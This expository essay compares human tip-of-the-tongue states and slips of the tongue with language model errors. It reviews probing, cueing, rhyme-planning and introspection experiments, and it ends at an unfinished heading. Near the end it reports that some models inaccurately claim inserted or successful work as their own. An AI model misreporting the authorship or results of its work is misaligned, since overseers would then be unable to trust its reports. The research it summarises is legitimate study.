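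A tip-of-the-tongue state is closer to what Reason called a lapse, a failure of memory, than to a slip. Someone who says "cat" for "dog" has replaced the right word with a wrong one, but a speaker in a tip-of-the-tongue state produces no replacement and usually stops or says that they can't find the word.

Slips and missing words may still draw on the same store of word forms. Tweney, Tkacz and Zaruba (1975) compared 302 slips, 68 of them from Freud, letter by letter with the intended words. The pattern of matches by letter position was similar to the one Brown and McNeill had found. The slips involved common words as well as rare ones, so the pattern does not depend on a word being hard to remember.

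### Why the word does not come

Most theories of speaking separate finding a word for a meaning from finding the word's sounds. *The Relationship Between the Phonological Processing Network and the Tip-of-the-Tongue Phenomenon* reports that researchers often trace the tip-of-the-tongue state to a failure to find the sounds, and describes two rival explanations. Under the blocking hypothesis, similar-sounding words get in the way, so "Concord" would block "Cornish". Under the transmission deficit hypothesis, the link between the word's meaning and its sounds is too weak to pass on enough activation.

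Hearing a word that sounds like the target should make retrieval harder if similar words block the target, but easier if the problem is a weak link, because the word activates some of the sounds the speaker needs. Ouyang, Cai and Zhang (2020), in *Aging Effects on Phonological and Semantic Priming in the Tip-of-the-Tongue*, asked people to name pictures of people and sometimes presented another name first. The results favour the weak-link hypothesis, because similar-sounding names reduced tip-of-the-tongue states, and did so more in older adults, who have these states more often.

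The first sound of a missing word is usually the most effective help in recalling it. *On the Tip of the Tongue* reviews this research and describes the cue as completing access to a word the speaker already knows. It also cites a 1965 study by the psychologist J. T. Hart on the feeling of knowing, in which people who can't recall an answer can often predict that they will recognise it.

When a language model answers wrongly, these results suggest testing whether it recognises the right answer, whether it gives that answer in other circumstances, and whether a small cue is enough to draw it out.

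### Recognising an answer the model never writes

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, begin with a definition of knowledge that does not depend on a single response. For each question, they collect correct and incorrect answers, give every answer a score, and pair each correct answer with each incorrect one. The degree of knowledge, $K$, is the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher:

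$$K = \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{(a,\,b)\,\in\,\Omega} \mathbb{1}\left[S(a) > S(b)\right]$$

$\Omega$ is the set of pairs, $a$ is the correct answer in a pair, $b$ is the incorrect one, and $S$ is the score. $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise, so a tie counts as a failure.

What counts as a model's knowledge depends on the score used to rank possible answers. An external score uses only the model's token probabilities, while an internal score can also use its hidden states. The model has hidden knowledge if an internal score ranks the answers clearly better than any external score does.

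One question in the study was which company makes the Volvo B58. It is a bus from Volvo Buses, but "B58" is also the name of a BMW engine. The table gives three scores for each candidate answer from Gemma 2 9B, a Google model.

| Candidate | Correct | Probability of writing it | Probability of calling it true | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
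| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four incorrect ones makes eight pairs. Ranking answers by the model's probability of writing them puts "Volvo" above three incorrect answers and "Volvo Buses" above none, which gives 3/8. Asking the model whether each answer is true gives 5/8, with a tie between "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group". The probe ranks all eight pairs correctly, although it would reject every candidate at a threshold of 0.5.

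Gekhman and colleagues repeated this on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They used three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and drew 1,000 answers per question at temperature 1, plus one greedy answer. They added the dataset's correct answer if it was missing. Averaged over the models, $K$ was 40% higher for the probe than for the best external score, in relative terms (a rise from 0.50 to 0.70 would count as 40%). The average increase was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama.

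In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the dataset's answer above every incorrect one even though the model never wrote that answer in 1,000 attempts. An answer with a probability of 0.3% would appear at least once in that many attempts about 95% of the time, so the model was very unlikely to produce these answers. A stricter count, which required that no correct answer appear in any wording, still gave 7.2%.

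Chance could explain a few of these cases but is unlikely to explain most of them. A random ranking would put the right answer above nine wrong ones for one question in ten, and above 99 wrong ones for one in a hundred. 1,000 attempts at a hard question probably produce many different wrong answers.

More importantly, the probe reads a hidden state computed after the model has received the complete answer. It therefore tests recognition, like showing someone the word "sampan" and asking if that was the one they wanted. Asking the model whether an answer is true also tests recognition, and this gave the best external score in every comparison. For Llama, it came close to the probe, while the scores based on writing the answer did much worse. Much of the knowledge that seemed hidden in Llama could therefore be detected by giving it the right answer and asking whether it was true.

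For the other two models, the claim depends partly on which external scores the researchers tried. Their definition requires the probe to beat every possible external score, but they tested only three, using one wording of each question. The gap exists for those three scores, but a better way of asking could make it smaller.

Recognizing the right answer also has limited practical use if the model never proposes it. Greedy decoding got 21.2% of the questions right on average. Choosing the answer with the highest probe score from 1,000 attempts raised this to 23.7%. When the researchers added the correct answer to those attempts, the probe chose correctly 32.0% of the time.

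### Stored facts that questions fail to reach

Probes need access to hidden states, which the companies behind the largest commercial models do not provide. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests for stored facts using only a model's behaviour. It uses "empty shelf" for a fact the model never stored and "lost key" for a fact it stored but can't reach.

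They extracted 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, which most developers use for training. To test whether a model had encoded a fact, they gave it the roughly 100 words of the article leading up to the answer and had it continue. In a second version, they replaced the last sentence with a question. The model responded eight times to each version, without writing out any reasoning first. They counted the fact as encoded if more than half of the responses to either version were right.

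To show that it could recall a fact, the model had to answer four questions without the article, getting each one right in more than half of its responses. The four were a direct question and a reverse question, each in two wordings. The answer to the direct question was the item that came second in the text, and the answer to the reverse question was the item that came first. For example, one fact was that the band Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club. The direct question is where Oasis played their first gig, and the reverse question is which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk.

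Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models this way, using about 4.5 million responses. The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. Without reasoning, they failed to recall 26% to 34% of them, and with reasoning they still failed on 11% to 12%.

Some of this gap arises because the standard for recall is stricter than the standard for encoding. A model counts as having encoded a fact if it passes one of two tests, but as able to recall it only if it answers all four questions correctly. If a model answered each question correctly 92% of the time and its failures were independent, it would miss at least one question on 28% of facts. Failures on the same fact are unlikely to be independent, so the true effect is probably smaller. The stricter standard also can't explain why GPT-5 missed 17% of its encoded facts on direct questions alone.

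The test for encoding could also overcount stored facts, because 100 words of an article may help a model work out an answer it never stored. The researchers tried to prevent this by choosing facts that were hard to guess from the text. If models still guessed some answers, the real share of stored facts would be somewhat lower.

Larger models encode more facts. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts the model had not encoded fell from 85% with 1 billion parameters to 23% with 27 billion. The share it had encoded but couldn't recall tended to grow with size, reaching up to 40% without reasoning. The share of commitment failures also grows in larger models, and the reason may be the same, since a model can only fail to produce a fact it knows if it has learned that fact first.

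The failures were most common when the question differed from the training conditions. The table shows how often two models recalled facts they had encoded. "Popular" and "rare" refer to the most-read and least-read fifths of the articles.

| Model and type of fact or question | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, popular | 85% | 96% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, rare | 63% | 83% |
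| GPT-5, direct question | 83% | 95% |
| GPT-5, reverse question | 74% | 93% |

Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones, so its trouble with rare facts was mostly in recalling them. Changing a question's wording made no measurable difference, but reversing its direction did. Researchers had already found that a model trained on "A is B" often can't answer a question that starts from B, and had often concluded that the model never learned the link in that direction.

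Results on multiple-choice questions suggest another explanation. When the right answer was one of four options, reverse questions were easier than direct ones for nine models and about equally hard for the other four. The models could recognise "Oasis" as the band but had more trouble producing the name. Calderon and colleagues compare this to the feeling of knowing, although a correct choice shows only recognition. Hart's participants also predicted, before seeing the answer, that they would recognise it.

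Reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the encoded facts that the models trained to reason could not recall directly, even though each question needed only one fact and no calculation. Reasoning also made these models' responses more consistent, which makes it less likely that it helped by producing more varied attempts. It recovered at most 20% of the facts they had not encoded, which suggests that it mainly helped them reach stored facts rather than work out answers from other facts. People do something similar when they go through related names or picture where they last heard a word.

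### What one token can bring back

*On the Tip of the Tongue* tested the counterpart of a first-sound cue by putting the first token of the right answer at the start of a model's response and letting greedy decoding continue. For an answer that begins with "Leonardo", the cue might be "Leon". The test excluded single-token answers, because the cue would be the whole answer.

Across 16 models with 270 million to 72 billion parameters, the cue corrected 22% to 49% of the errors on three sets of English questions. Without the cue, Llama 3.1 70B got 3,058 of 12,253 questions wrong. The cue corrected 47% of those errors but also made 4% of the right answers wrong.

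Accuracy depended on the content of the cue. A random token lowered it by about 23 percentage points on average. In tests on the two larger Llama models, a plausible but wrong first token lowered it by 7 to 15 points. In a test on Llama 3.1 8B, a general opening such as "my answer is" made almost no difference.

A token can contain much more than a first sound. In English, the first tokens averaged three to four characters, and some were whole words. In Russian, they were often a single letter. The cue raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B by 20 points in English and 9 points in Russian on the same questions, so part of the benefit must come from the information in the cue.

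The two explanations of tip-of-the-tongue states also offer a way to sort these errors. If the right first token ranks just behind the top-ranked token, a few competing tokens seem to be blocking it, but if it ranks below a thousand others, the link from the question to the answer must be weak. The table gives averages over the 16 models.

| Rank of the right first token | Share of errors | Corrected by the cue |
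|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 | 22% | 66% |
| 6 to 50 | 30% | 51% |
| 51 to 1,000 | 27% | 38% |
| Below 1,000 | 14% | 30% |

In the remaining 7% of errors, the model had started with the right token and gone wrong later. The cue worked best when the right token was already a close competitor, as in the commitment failures described earlier. But it also corrected nearly a third of the errors in which the model had ranked the right token below a thousand others. Those errors are more like failing to find a word, if the model had stored the fact.

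### Whether the cue gives the answer away

A cue can help someone who does not know the answer. A person told that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with P may guess Paris without remembering anything about those games. So if a cue corrects a model's error, that does not prove the model had stored the fact.

*On the Tip of the Tongue* addresses this with a crossed-cue control. The researchers took questions for which the right first token was not among the model's likely candidates. They paired questions with the same type of answer, such as two that ask for a place, and swapped the first tokens. For each question, each model continued once from the right first token and once from the paired question's, which could not begin a correct answer. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers looked at cases where the model had given the two tokens similar probabilities, with neither more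 than about 2.7 times as probable as the other.

If the cue only supplied information, the model should continue from either start with similar confidence. The researchers measured confidence by how concentrated the model's probabilities were as it wrote the rest of the answer.

| Model | Right start continued more confidently |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 65.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 64.2% |
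| Gemma 3 12B | 60.0% |

Chance would give 50%. With more than 1,400 questions per model, these differences are far too large to be accidental, but they are modest. A model would score 67% if it always preferred the right start on a third of the questions and had no preference on the rest. It would score 60% if that share were a fifth.

Recognition may not explain all of the preference either. The right start always leads to at least one answer that fits every detail of the question, while a start from another question may lead to none. A model could be more confident after the right start for that reason, even if it hasn't stored the fact. Llama 3.1 8B still showed the preference when the researchers used narrower types, such as cities instead of places, and when both wrong starts had led to answers of the right kind. These results weaken the objection but don't remove it.

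Better evidence comes from comparing the cue with reasoning. The researchers let two Llama models reason about each question 16 times and counted a question as solved if any attempt was right. In the 8B model, reasoning solved 77% of the errors that the cue corrected, compared with 59% of all errors. In the 70B model, the figures were 62% and 47%. This scoring is lenient, and some of the successes may be lucky guesses. But the two kinds of help overlap more than they would if the cue simply gave answers away.

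Llama 3.1 8B's confidence in an answer did not reliably identify the right first character. The researchers had the model complete an answer from each of the 26 letters and 10 digits, then chose the answer to which it gave the highest probability. This raised accuracy by only 2 points, although 64% of the questions had a right answer among the 36. When the model's own first character was wrong, it continued from the right one more confidently than from a typical alternative in 83% of cases, but more confidently than from its own wrong one in only 40%.

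### Names missing after a description

In Brown and McNeill's procedure, people hear a definition and try to find the word. None of these experiments follows it, but *Before the Word* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026) comes closer. Three small models, with about 0.5 to 4 billion parameters, had to name 200 objects from descriptions that left out the names.

He compared the hidden state after each description with the states for the object's name and ten other names. The score was 1 if the right name was the closest match, 1/2 if it was second, and so on, so guessing would average 0.27. At the best layers, the models averaged between 0.73 and 0.91, which means the states they formed from descriptions alone carried information about the names.

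The evidence is less consistent than these scores suggest. Patchscopes, the method that has the model describe a hidden state, stayed close to chance. Copying the last token's state from halfway through the network into another prompt barely made the name more likely. At that depth, the effect was large only when Cárdenas Piepereit copied the states for the entire description, which is almost the same as giving the model the description again. Three quarters of the way through, the last token's state alone made the name much more likely than a state from an unrelated description did.

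The cases most like a missing word were those in which a model failed to name an object but could pick out the right description for it. By one measure, information about the name was weaker in these cases than in those where the model had named a similar object, but by another measure it was about the same.

He also tested whether each model had a stable idea of the object by comparing its state after one description with its state after a paraphrase. In Phi-3-mini, the states matched about as well for objects it failed to name (0.87) as for objects it named (0.83). In SmolLM2, they matched less well for objects it failed to name (0.78) than for objects it named (0.93), but that difference did not hold up under further checks. The third model had too few usable pairs. The other two had about 30 pairs each, which isn't enough to settle whether a model usually still has a stable idea of an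 object it fails to name.

Cárdenas Piepereit planned to give the models hints, such as a first letter or syllable, and to look for the name's first letter in their hidden states, but did not run these tests. The tests would give direct evidence on whether a model can have part of a word, as the students had part of "sampan".

### A missing word without the feeling

The closest match to a tip-of-the-tongue state is a fact that a model reproduces in its original context, fails to give when asked directly, and produces after reasoning or when given one token as a hint. Errors fit less well when the start of the right answer was already a likely output and the model ranked another one higher. If no cue, context or reasoning corrects an error, the model probably does not know the fact.

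Schwartz (2006), in *Tip-of-the-tongue states as metacognition*, argues that a tip-of-the-tongue state is the feeling that a word will come, not the fact that it is temporarily out of reach. *Introduction and History of Research on Tip-of-the-Tongue States* likewise holds that without the feeling there is only a failure to recall. By that standard, none of these experiments found a tip-of-the-tongue state in a model, because even the closest match lacks the feeling.

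People can know part of a word even without the feeling that it is on the tip of their tongue. *What does a person in a "TOT" state know* describes an experiment with 56 participants who could detect some properties of a word even when they said they did not know it. This is a better human comparison than the tip-of-the-tongue state for a model that ranks the right answer first but never writes it.

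The larger difference is that models usually give a fluent wrong answer, whereas William James wrote that a person trying to recall a forgotten name immediately rejects any wrong one, as happened with "Concord" and "Cornish". Llama's preference for its own wrong start suggests that little inside it worked against that answer.

However, the experiments gave the models little chance to do otherwise. The cueing study prompted models to give only the exact answer, and Calderon and colleagues asked for only short answers. Brown and McNeill, by contrast, told their students to raise a hand when a word would not come. A model with the same option might use it at least sometimes, because all 16 models in the cueing study tended to spread their probability more widely over possible first tokens when they were about to answer wrongly.

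Calling these wrong answers slips would also stretch the condition that the right content was present. When a speaker says "cat" for "dog", the word "dog" is active. A model can have a fact stored in its weights without that fact being active in the hidden states from which it answers. A probe that reads those states only after someone has supplied "Volvo Buses" can't show whether the fact was active when the model answered or only stored.

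## Whether a model plans an answer and notices when its output departs from it

A fact can be active inside a model when it answers without being what the model planned to say. Someone who means to say "dog" may also be thinking about cats, but saying "cat" is a slip only because they had chosen "dog". For a model to slip, it needs a state that sets what it should say, much as the shopping list in Anscombe's example sets what the shopper should buy. If a model has such a state, researchers should be able to change the output by changing the state. They may also be able to detect the model noticing a mismatch between the state and its output, as speakers do when they correct themselves.

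### Information that is present but not used

A probe can succeed for reasons that have little to do with how a model produces its answer. For example, Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, cite John Hewitt and Percy Liang's finding that a flexible enough probe can reach high accuracy by memorising labels. Hewitt and Liang addressed this by comparing the probe with one trained on random labels, much as He and colleagues corrected the scores of their grammar probes.

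The other problem is that a model can hold information without using it, and this remedy doesn't help with that. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its output many steps ahead, but the model needs no plan to add 2 each time. Yonatan Belinkov's 2022 review of probing also distinguishes between holding information and using it.

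The philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein set four requirements for calling a state in a language model belief-like. The state should be accurate, cohere with the model's other states of the same kind, and work the same way across different subjects, and the model should use it. Qwen3-0.6B's verdicts on the logic problems were fairly accurate, but it's harder to say whether the model used them. The verdict probably influenced the margin between YES and NO, but it never changed an answer. To find out, researchers would have to alter the verdict inside the model and see whether the margin moved.

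### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Rhyming poetry is useful for testing whether a model plans ahead, because the end of a line has to rhyme with the line before. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The model might have written most of that line before looking for a rhyme, or it might have picked "rabbit" first and written towards it.

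The researchers used a second network that approximates part of the model's computation with 30 million "features", many of which respond to a single recognisable concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) recounts how the researchers then suppressed both features and added one for "green" from another poem. This changed the ending only at the line break, not at any other position they tried.

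In another test on 25 poems, adding the feature for a new word made the model end its line with that word 70% of the time. The words before it changed too. For example, after a first line about the moon's gentle light, the model originally wrote about the peaceful night. With the feature for "green" added, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

This is much stronger evidence than a probe could give, because the researchers changed the model's internal state and the output changed accordingly. However, they found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined, either because their method missed some or because the model doesn't always plan. Both "rabbit" and "habit" were also active at the line break, so the model had candidates by then but had not necessarily selected one.

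### Planning forwards and backwards

Hanna and Ameisen use this experiment to define planning. A model plans a later word if it has an internal state for that word, and the state causes it to produce both the word itself (forward planning) and suitable words leading up to it (backward planning). In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model might have a state for "Austin" as soon as it reaches "Texas". That state could cause it to produce "Austin" later, but is unlikely to cause the "is" in between, which anyone could predict without knowing the capital.

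They tested five Qwen3 models on shorter examples, such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the natural continuation is "an accountant". To choose "an" over "a", a model needs some information about the noun that follows. The smallest models always chose "a". The 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it, and features for "accountant" were active before it wrote the article. Switching those features off made "an" less likely. In models that had wrongly chosen "a", raising the features to five times their usual strength made "an" much more likely.

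The smaller models also made an error that looks a little like a slip. They could work out how many dogs remained after some had left, but they wrote "there are 1 dog". The correct number did not affect the verb before it. The models made this error regularly, however, whereas a speaker who says "are" for "is" usually gets it right the next time.

### How common planning is

Longer plans seem to be less common. Hanna and Ameisen found that Qwen3 models often identified a rhyme ahead of time but seldom wrote the line to lead up to it. Ma and Rui looked for plans in three families of open models. They copied the hidden state at the line break from one couplet into another with a different rhyme, then counted how often the second line took the copied rhyme. Jacopin ran a similar test on small models. The table compares these results with Anthropic's.

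| Model | Signs of the coming rhyme at the line break | Effect of changing the state there |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | In about half the poems | New word ended the line in 70% of cases |
| Gemma-3-27B | Yes | Up to 63% of lines took the new rhyme |
| Qwen3-32B | Yes | Almost none |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Yes | Almost none |
| Small models tested by Jacopin (0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters) | None beyond the level found mid-line | 11 of 1,260 lines, against 4 without the change |

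Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B are clear cases of models not using information that a probe can find, at least at the line break. Both models still rhymed because they attended to the last word of the first line while writing the second, and changing the state at that word changed the rhyme. Gemma-3-27B also relied on that word in its earlier layers, but from around layer 30 the rhyme depended on the state at the line break instead. Ma and Rui traced most of this transfer to five attention components.

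*What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, which appears to contradict Jacopin's negative result. The disagreement may partly come from different definitions of planning. *What's the plan?* counts a rhyme that emerges at the end of the first line as forward planning, and that may include information the model reads from the last word. Jacopin says his result limits where Anthropic's finding holds but doesn't refute it, because his models were far smaller and he had to search for features in a different way.

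One of Jacopin's results resembles the human error of saying a later word too early. When he added a word at the line break to try to change the rhyme, the small models usually wrote it immediately. In one set of 720 lines, it became the first word in 703, and the rhyme six words later stayed the same. The resemblance is limited, because Jacopin added the word himself and nothing suggests that the models planned to use it at the end of the line.

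A speaker who says "cat" for "dog" only needs to have chosen one word, so a slip doesn't require planning six words ahead. In a model, though, such a short plan is hard to tell from the output scores. If "dog" scores highest just before the choice, that could equally be called the plan or the result. By contrast, a plan that forms at the line break leaves several steps in which the output could depart from it. The clearest sign of a slip would be a poem in which a model had settled on "rabbit" but produced another word without any intervention. The experiments on rhyme instead changed the plan, and the output followed the new plan.

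### Other candidates for what a model is set to say

A model can also settle on a topic. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) gave Llama 3.1 70B open requests such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", and sampled 50 responses to each. In all eight subjects they tried, the version trained to follow instructions repeated the same topic across responses much more often than the base version did. So the trained model has often more or less settled on the topic before the first token.

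Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* offers a more general candidate measure of what a model intends to say. According to *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), a summary of that work, the method finds the concepts that a model's internal states are "poised to verbalize" by measuring how each state affects later output, averaged over many contexts. These concepts are closer to an intention than anything a probe finds, because the method identifies them by their effects on output. But an average over many contexts can be wrong about a particular one, and "dog" and "cat" might both be poised when a speaker or a model says "cat".

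### Broersen's argument that knowledge never guides output

Some philosophers would say the search for such a state is hopeless. Broersen (2025), in *The Knowledge-Behaviour Disconnect in LLM-based Chatbots*, accepts that chatbots have knowledge in a practical sense, because they give so many correct answers, but denies that they ever act on it. If he is right, a model is never set to give an answer because of what it knows, so a wrong answer can't be a departure from such an answer.

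Broersen's main example is chess. A chatbot can recite all the rules, including obscure ones that amateurs forget, and then play an illegal move. On his account, it learned the rules from texts about rules and the moves from records of games, and nothing connects the two. Its moves usually agree with the rules only because the people who wrote the texts knew the rules and followed them.

To show that more training wouldn't help, he imagines a model trained on books that state the rules of chess wrongly but contain only correct games. The model would play correctly but, if asked, give rules that its own moves broke. He argues that this couldn't happen in a system whose knowledge guided its behaviour. He concludes that predicting tokens can't connect knowledge to behaviour, and that more training only hides the lack of a connection.

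The thought experiment proves less than Broersen needs. It may well be possible to train a model whose moves don't follow the rules it states, but the two may still be connected in models trained on ordinary text, where using one to predict the other would improve the model's predictions. People can also state a rule without following it. A pupil may learn that an English sentence must never end with a preposition, repeat the rule in a test, and go on ending sentences with prepositions. We wouldn't conclude from this that none of the pupil's knowledge guides what they say.

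The illegal moves are evidence that the connection sometimes fails, but Broersen claims it never exists. Experiments that change a model's internal states are evidence against his claim. When Shi inserted a description of a person's new country into a model, the model named that country's head of state more often. The "accountant" features also changed the article. Broersen could answer that he means knowledge a chatbot can state, not internal states. That distinction is fair, and Shi's other result supports him, since models could repeat a newly learned citizenship and then fail to use it.

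Stated knowledge can guide a model's output once it is in the text. Broersen concedes in a footnote that instructions in a prompt work as knowledge on which behaviour depends, though he thinks they create new gaps elsewhere. A model that writes out the rule for how a bishop moves before choosing a move has that rule in its context, just as it would have an instruction, though it may still ignore it. This doesn't refute the weaker claim that models often state things that don't guide what they do next. That claim is a good reason not to assume that a correct statement elsewhere in a conversation reveals what a model was set to say.

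Broersen also considers the objection that people fail to act on what they know. He replies that people repair the inconsistency when someone points it out, by giving reasons, changing their behaviour or changing their mind. He argues that a chatbot apologises because training taught it to apologise when users complain, and that it may then make the same mistake again. This moves the argument from planning to monitoring, where there is more to test.

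### How speakers catch their own errors

In Alderete and colleagues' corpus, speakers corrected 88% of substitutions like "cat" for "dog". The true rate may be lower, since listeners recognise a substitution most easily when the speaker corrects it. Even so, speakers have some way of comparing what they said with what they meant.

Levelt proposed that speakers catch their errors by listening to themselves. In his words, as quoted in *A Comprehension- or a Production-Based Monitor?*, speech is "perceived, parsed and checked" against what the speaker intended. An outer loop checks words the speaker has said aloud. An inner loop checks words the speaker has planned but not yet said, so it can stop some errors before anyone hears them. This inner loop is also one explanation of why sound errors tend to form real words. *Brain Structures and Cognitive Abilities Important for the Self-Monitoring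 of Speech Errors* points out that the theory is attractive because it needs no special system for detecting errors, since speakers use the system they already use to understand other people.

Nozari, Dell and Schwartz proposed in 2011 that the inner check works without listening, using a signal produced by speaking itself. *Towards a New Model of Verbal Monitoring* describes their account, in which a monitor measures the conflict between competing words. Conflict is high when two words are almost equally active, and an error is then more likely.

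The earlier example of spreading activation shows how this could work. "Dog" normally led "cat" by 0.214, but on the attempt where noise made "cat" win, "cat" led by only 0.016. Suppose a monitor raises an alarm whenever the gap is below some limit, and the noise again has a standard deviation of 0.1.

| Alarm when the gap is below | Slips it catches | False alarms when "dog" wins |
|---|---|---|
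| 0.05 | 52% | 6% |
| 0.10 | 80% | 16% |

So the size of the gap is informative but not very precise. Because correct attempts are far more common than slips, most alarms would be false at either limit. The gap also doesn't indicate which of the two words the speaker intended, so the speaker would need something else to correct the slip.

Some people with aphasia understand speech well but rarely notice their own errors, and others show the opposite pattern, which is hard to explain if monitoring relies on comprehension. Ardi Roelofs, who worked with Levelt, argues in *Self-Monitoring in Speaking* that neither this nor the other main evidence for the conflict account is conclusive. Speakers may well use both comprehension and conflict to monitor their speech. Nozari, Dell and Schwartz themselves allow that people monitor speech they have already uttered by listening to it.

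A language model already has part of what the outer loop requires, because the same network processes both the user's words and its own. A small logit margin could serve as a conflict signal, but it would miss many of the errors described in earlier sections. Qwen3-0.6B's margin favoured YES on every logic problem, usually by a lot, so there was little conflict to detect.

### A word the model disowns

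In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested whether a model compares its output with an earlier intention. He gave several Claude models a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind. He then replaced each model's reply with a random word, such as "bread", and asked the model whether it had said that word intentionally or by accident. The models typically answered that it was an accident.

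That answer alone proves little, since "bread" was an odd response to the sentence and a model could work that out by rereading the text. Lindsey therefore kept the text the same and changed the model's internal activity. He recorded the activity when the model was about to talk about bread, subtracted its average activity for other words, and added the difference to the hidden states over the original sentence. The model then often accepted the word as its own, and sometimes made up a reason why it had thought of bread.

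He repeated this with 50 pairs of sentences and words. As a control, he injected the concept of an unrelated word to test whether any injection would have the same effect. He also checked whether the model could still copy out the sentence. Injecting the right concept after the inserted word, during the question about whether it was an accident, did not produce a similar effect. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the largest drop in how often they disowned the word, and many of the other models showed a smaller one. In Opus 4.1, the effect was strongest when he injected the concept a little over halfway through the layers.

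This addresses part of Broersen's reply. The question was the same each time, so a trained habit of apologising when challenged can't explain why the model apologised in one case and not the other. Its response depended on a state it had computed before the word appeared.

It is less certain that this state was an intention. The injection made bread part of how the model had processed the sentence. If the model then checked whether "bread" fitted that context, it would accept the word without having recorded a decision to say it. Lindsey allows for a range of possibilities between rereading the input and consulting a stored intention, and warns that the mechanism may be shallow. A person who finds "bread" in a transcript of their own words might judge it in a similar way, by asking what they were thinking about at the time.

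### Follow-ups and criticism

G. and Lindsey ran a related test on Llama 3.1 70B. They asked the model to think of something, such as a food, started its answer with "Haggis is", and told it to report afterwards whether someone else had written the opening. On five topics where the model usually detected the insertion, it gave the verdict "prefilled" a probability between 0.56 and 0.99. They then replaced what the model had stored while reading the user's request with what it would have stored for a request to describe haggis. The probability fell below 0.01 on four topics and to 0.16 on the other.

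They could also make the model report an insertion that had never happened. When the model had chosen its own food, replacing the stored request caused this false alarm in all eight subjects at some setting. The replacement worked even after the model had finished its answer. The comparison therefore seems to happen only when the model has to give a verdict, whereas a speaker's inner loop runs all the time.

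Calling the stored state an intention is a problem here as well. A request to describe haggis contains the topic, so the swap changes what the model was asked to do along with anything it had planned. The model may have noticed only that an answer about pizza doesn't fit that request. The detections before the swap are harder to explain this way, because haggis is a good answer to a request to think of a food. Lindsey took part in both studies, so this one is also not an independent replication.

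The same experiments found a second signal, closer to the conflict account. When an inserted opening went against the topic the model would have chosen, its probabilities for the following tokens became more spread out. The researchers traced such changes partly to an internal measure of how surprising the latest token was. But this signal didn't drive the model's explicit verdict, which stayed the same when they transferred only the part of the swap that carried information about surprise. The model can thus detect a mismatch internally without that affecting what it reports.

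The sharpest criticism concerns a different experiment of Lindsey's, in which models had to report whether someone had injected a concept into their states. Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found that open models can also detect injections, with a signal that is clear in the middle layers and weaker by the output. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) added a condition in which the prompt pushed the model towards a concept without any injection. Four open models often reported an injection there too. They seemed to detect something unusual without being able to tell what kind of thing it was.

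Singh and colleagues conclude that there is not yet enough evidence that models monitor their own states in the strong sense of having one state about another. They did not test the disowned word. Their objection matters less for slips than for introspection, because catching a slip may not require a state about another state. In the conflict account, a speaker's monitor responds when two words are almost equally active, which is a simple measure of activity, much like a detector of unusual states.

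### Turning back without being asked

Lindsey asked the models about the inserted word, but speakers usually correct themselves without being asked. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, provide some evidence on whether models do too. They collected simple choices that a model made consistently, such as preferring indie games to blockbuster games, then inserted text arguing for the other option and let the model continue.

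When the inserted text was part of its reasoning, Claude Opus 4.5 abandoned the inserted position in 48.6% of cases. In one example, the reasoning praised the scale and polish of blockbusters, and the model then wrote that some of its best moments had come from smaller games. All eight models in the main comparison turned away from inserted text far more often when it opposed their usual preference than when it agreed with it, so a general tendency to change course does not fully explain the result.

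When asked afterwards whether any of its text had come from someone else, Opus 4.5 answered yes for 9% to 35% of the opposing insertions, depending on where they were, and never for text it had written itself. Stronger prompting raised detection of inserted reasoning to as much as 95%. Across models, detecting an insertion was almost uncorrelated with turning away from it (0.08). In a quarter of the cases with inserted reasoning, Opus 4.5 returned to its usual answer but still answered that the inserted words were its own.

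Speakers, too, can change course without remarking on an error. But these figures aren't comparable with the 88% for human substitutions, because someone else wrote the words and the model went back to a preference, not a correct answer. The models' reports about authorship also depended on things other than authorship. In programming tasks, for instance, GPT-5.2 and Gemini were more likely to claim work as their own if it had succeeded. A better comparison would start from errors the model made itself, such as when random sampling picked a token over a more probable one, and count how often the model went back to the more probable one.

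There is reason to expect models to correct errors less often when the errors come from their own preferences. In the cueing experiments, Llama 3.1 8B usually continued its own wrong start more confidently than the right one. A model that corrects itself only when the text departs from what it would have written would not correct such an error.

### The seahorse emoji

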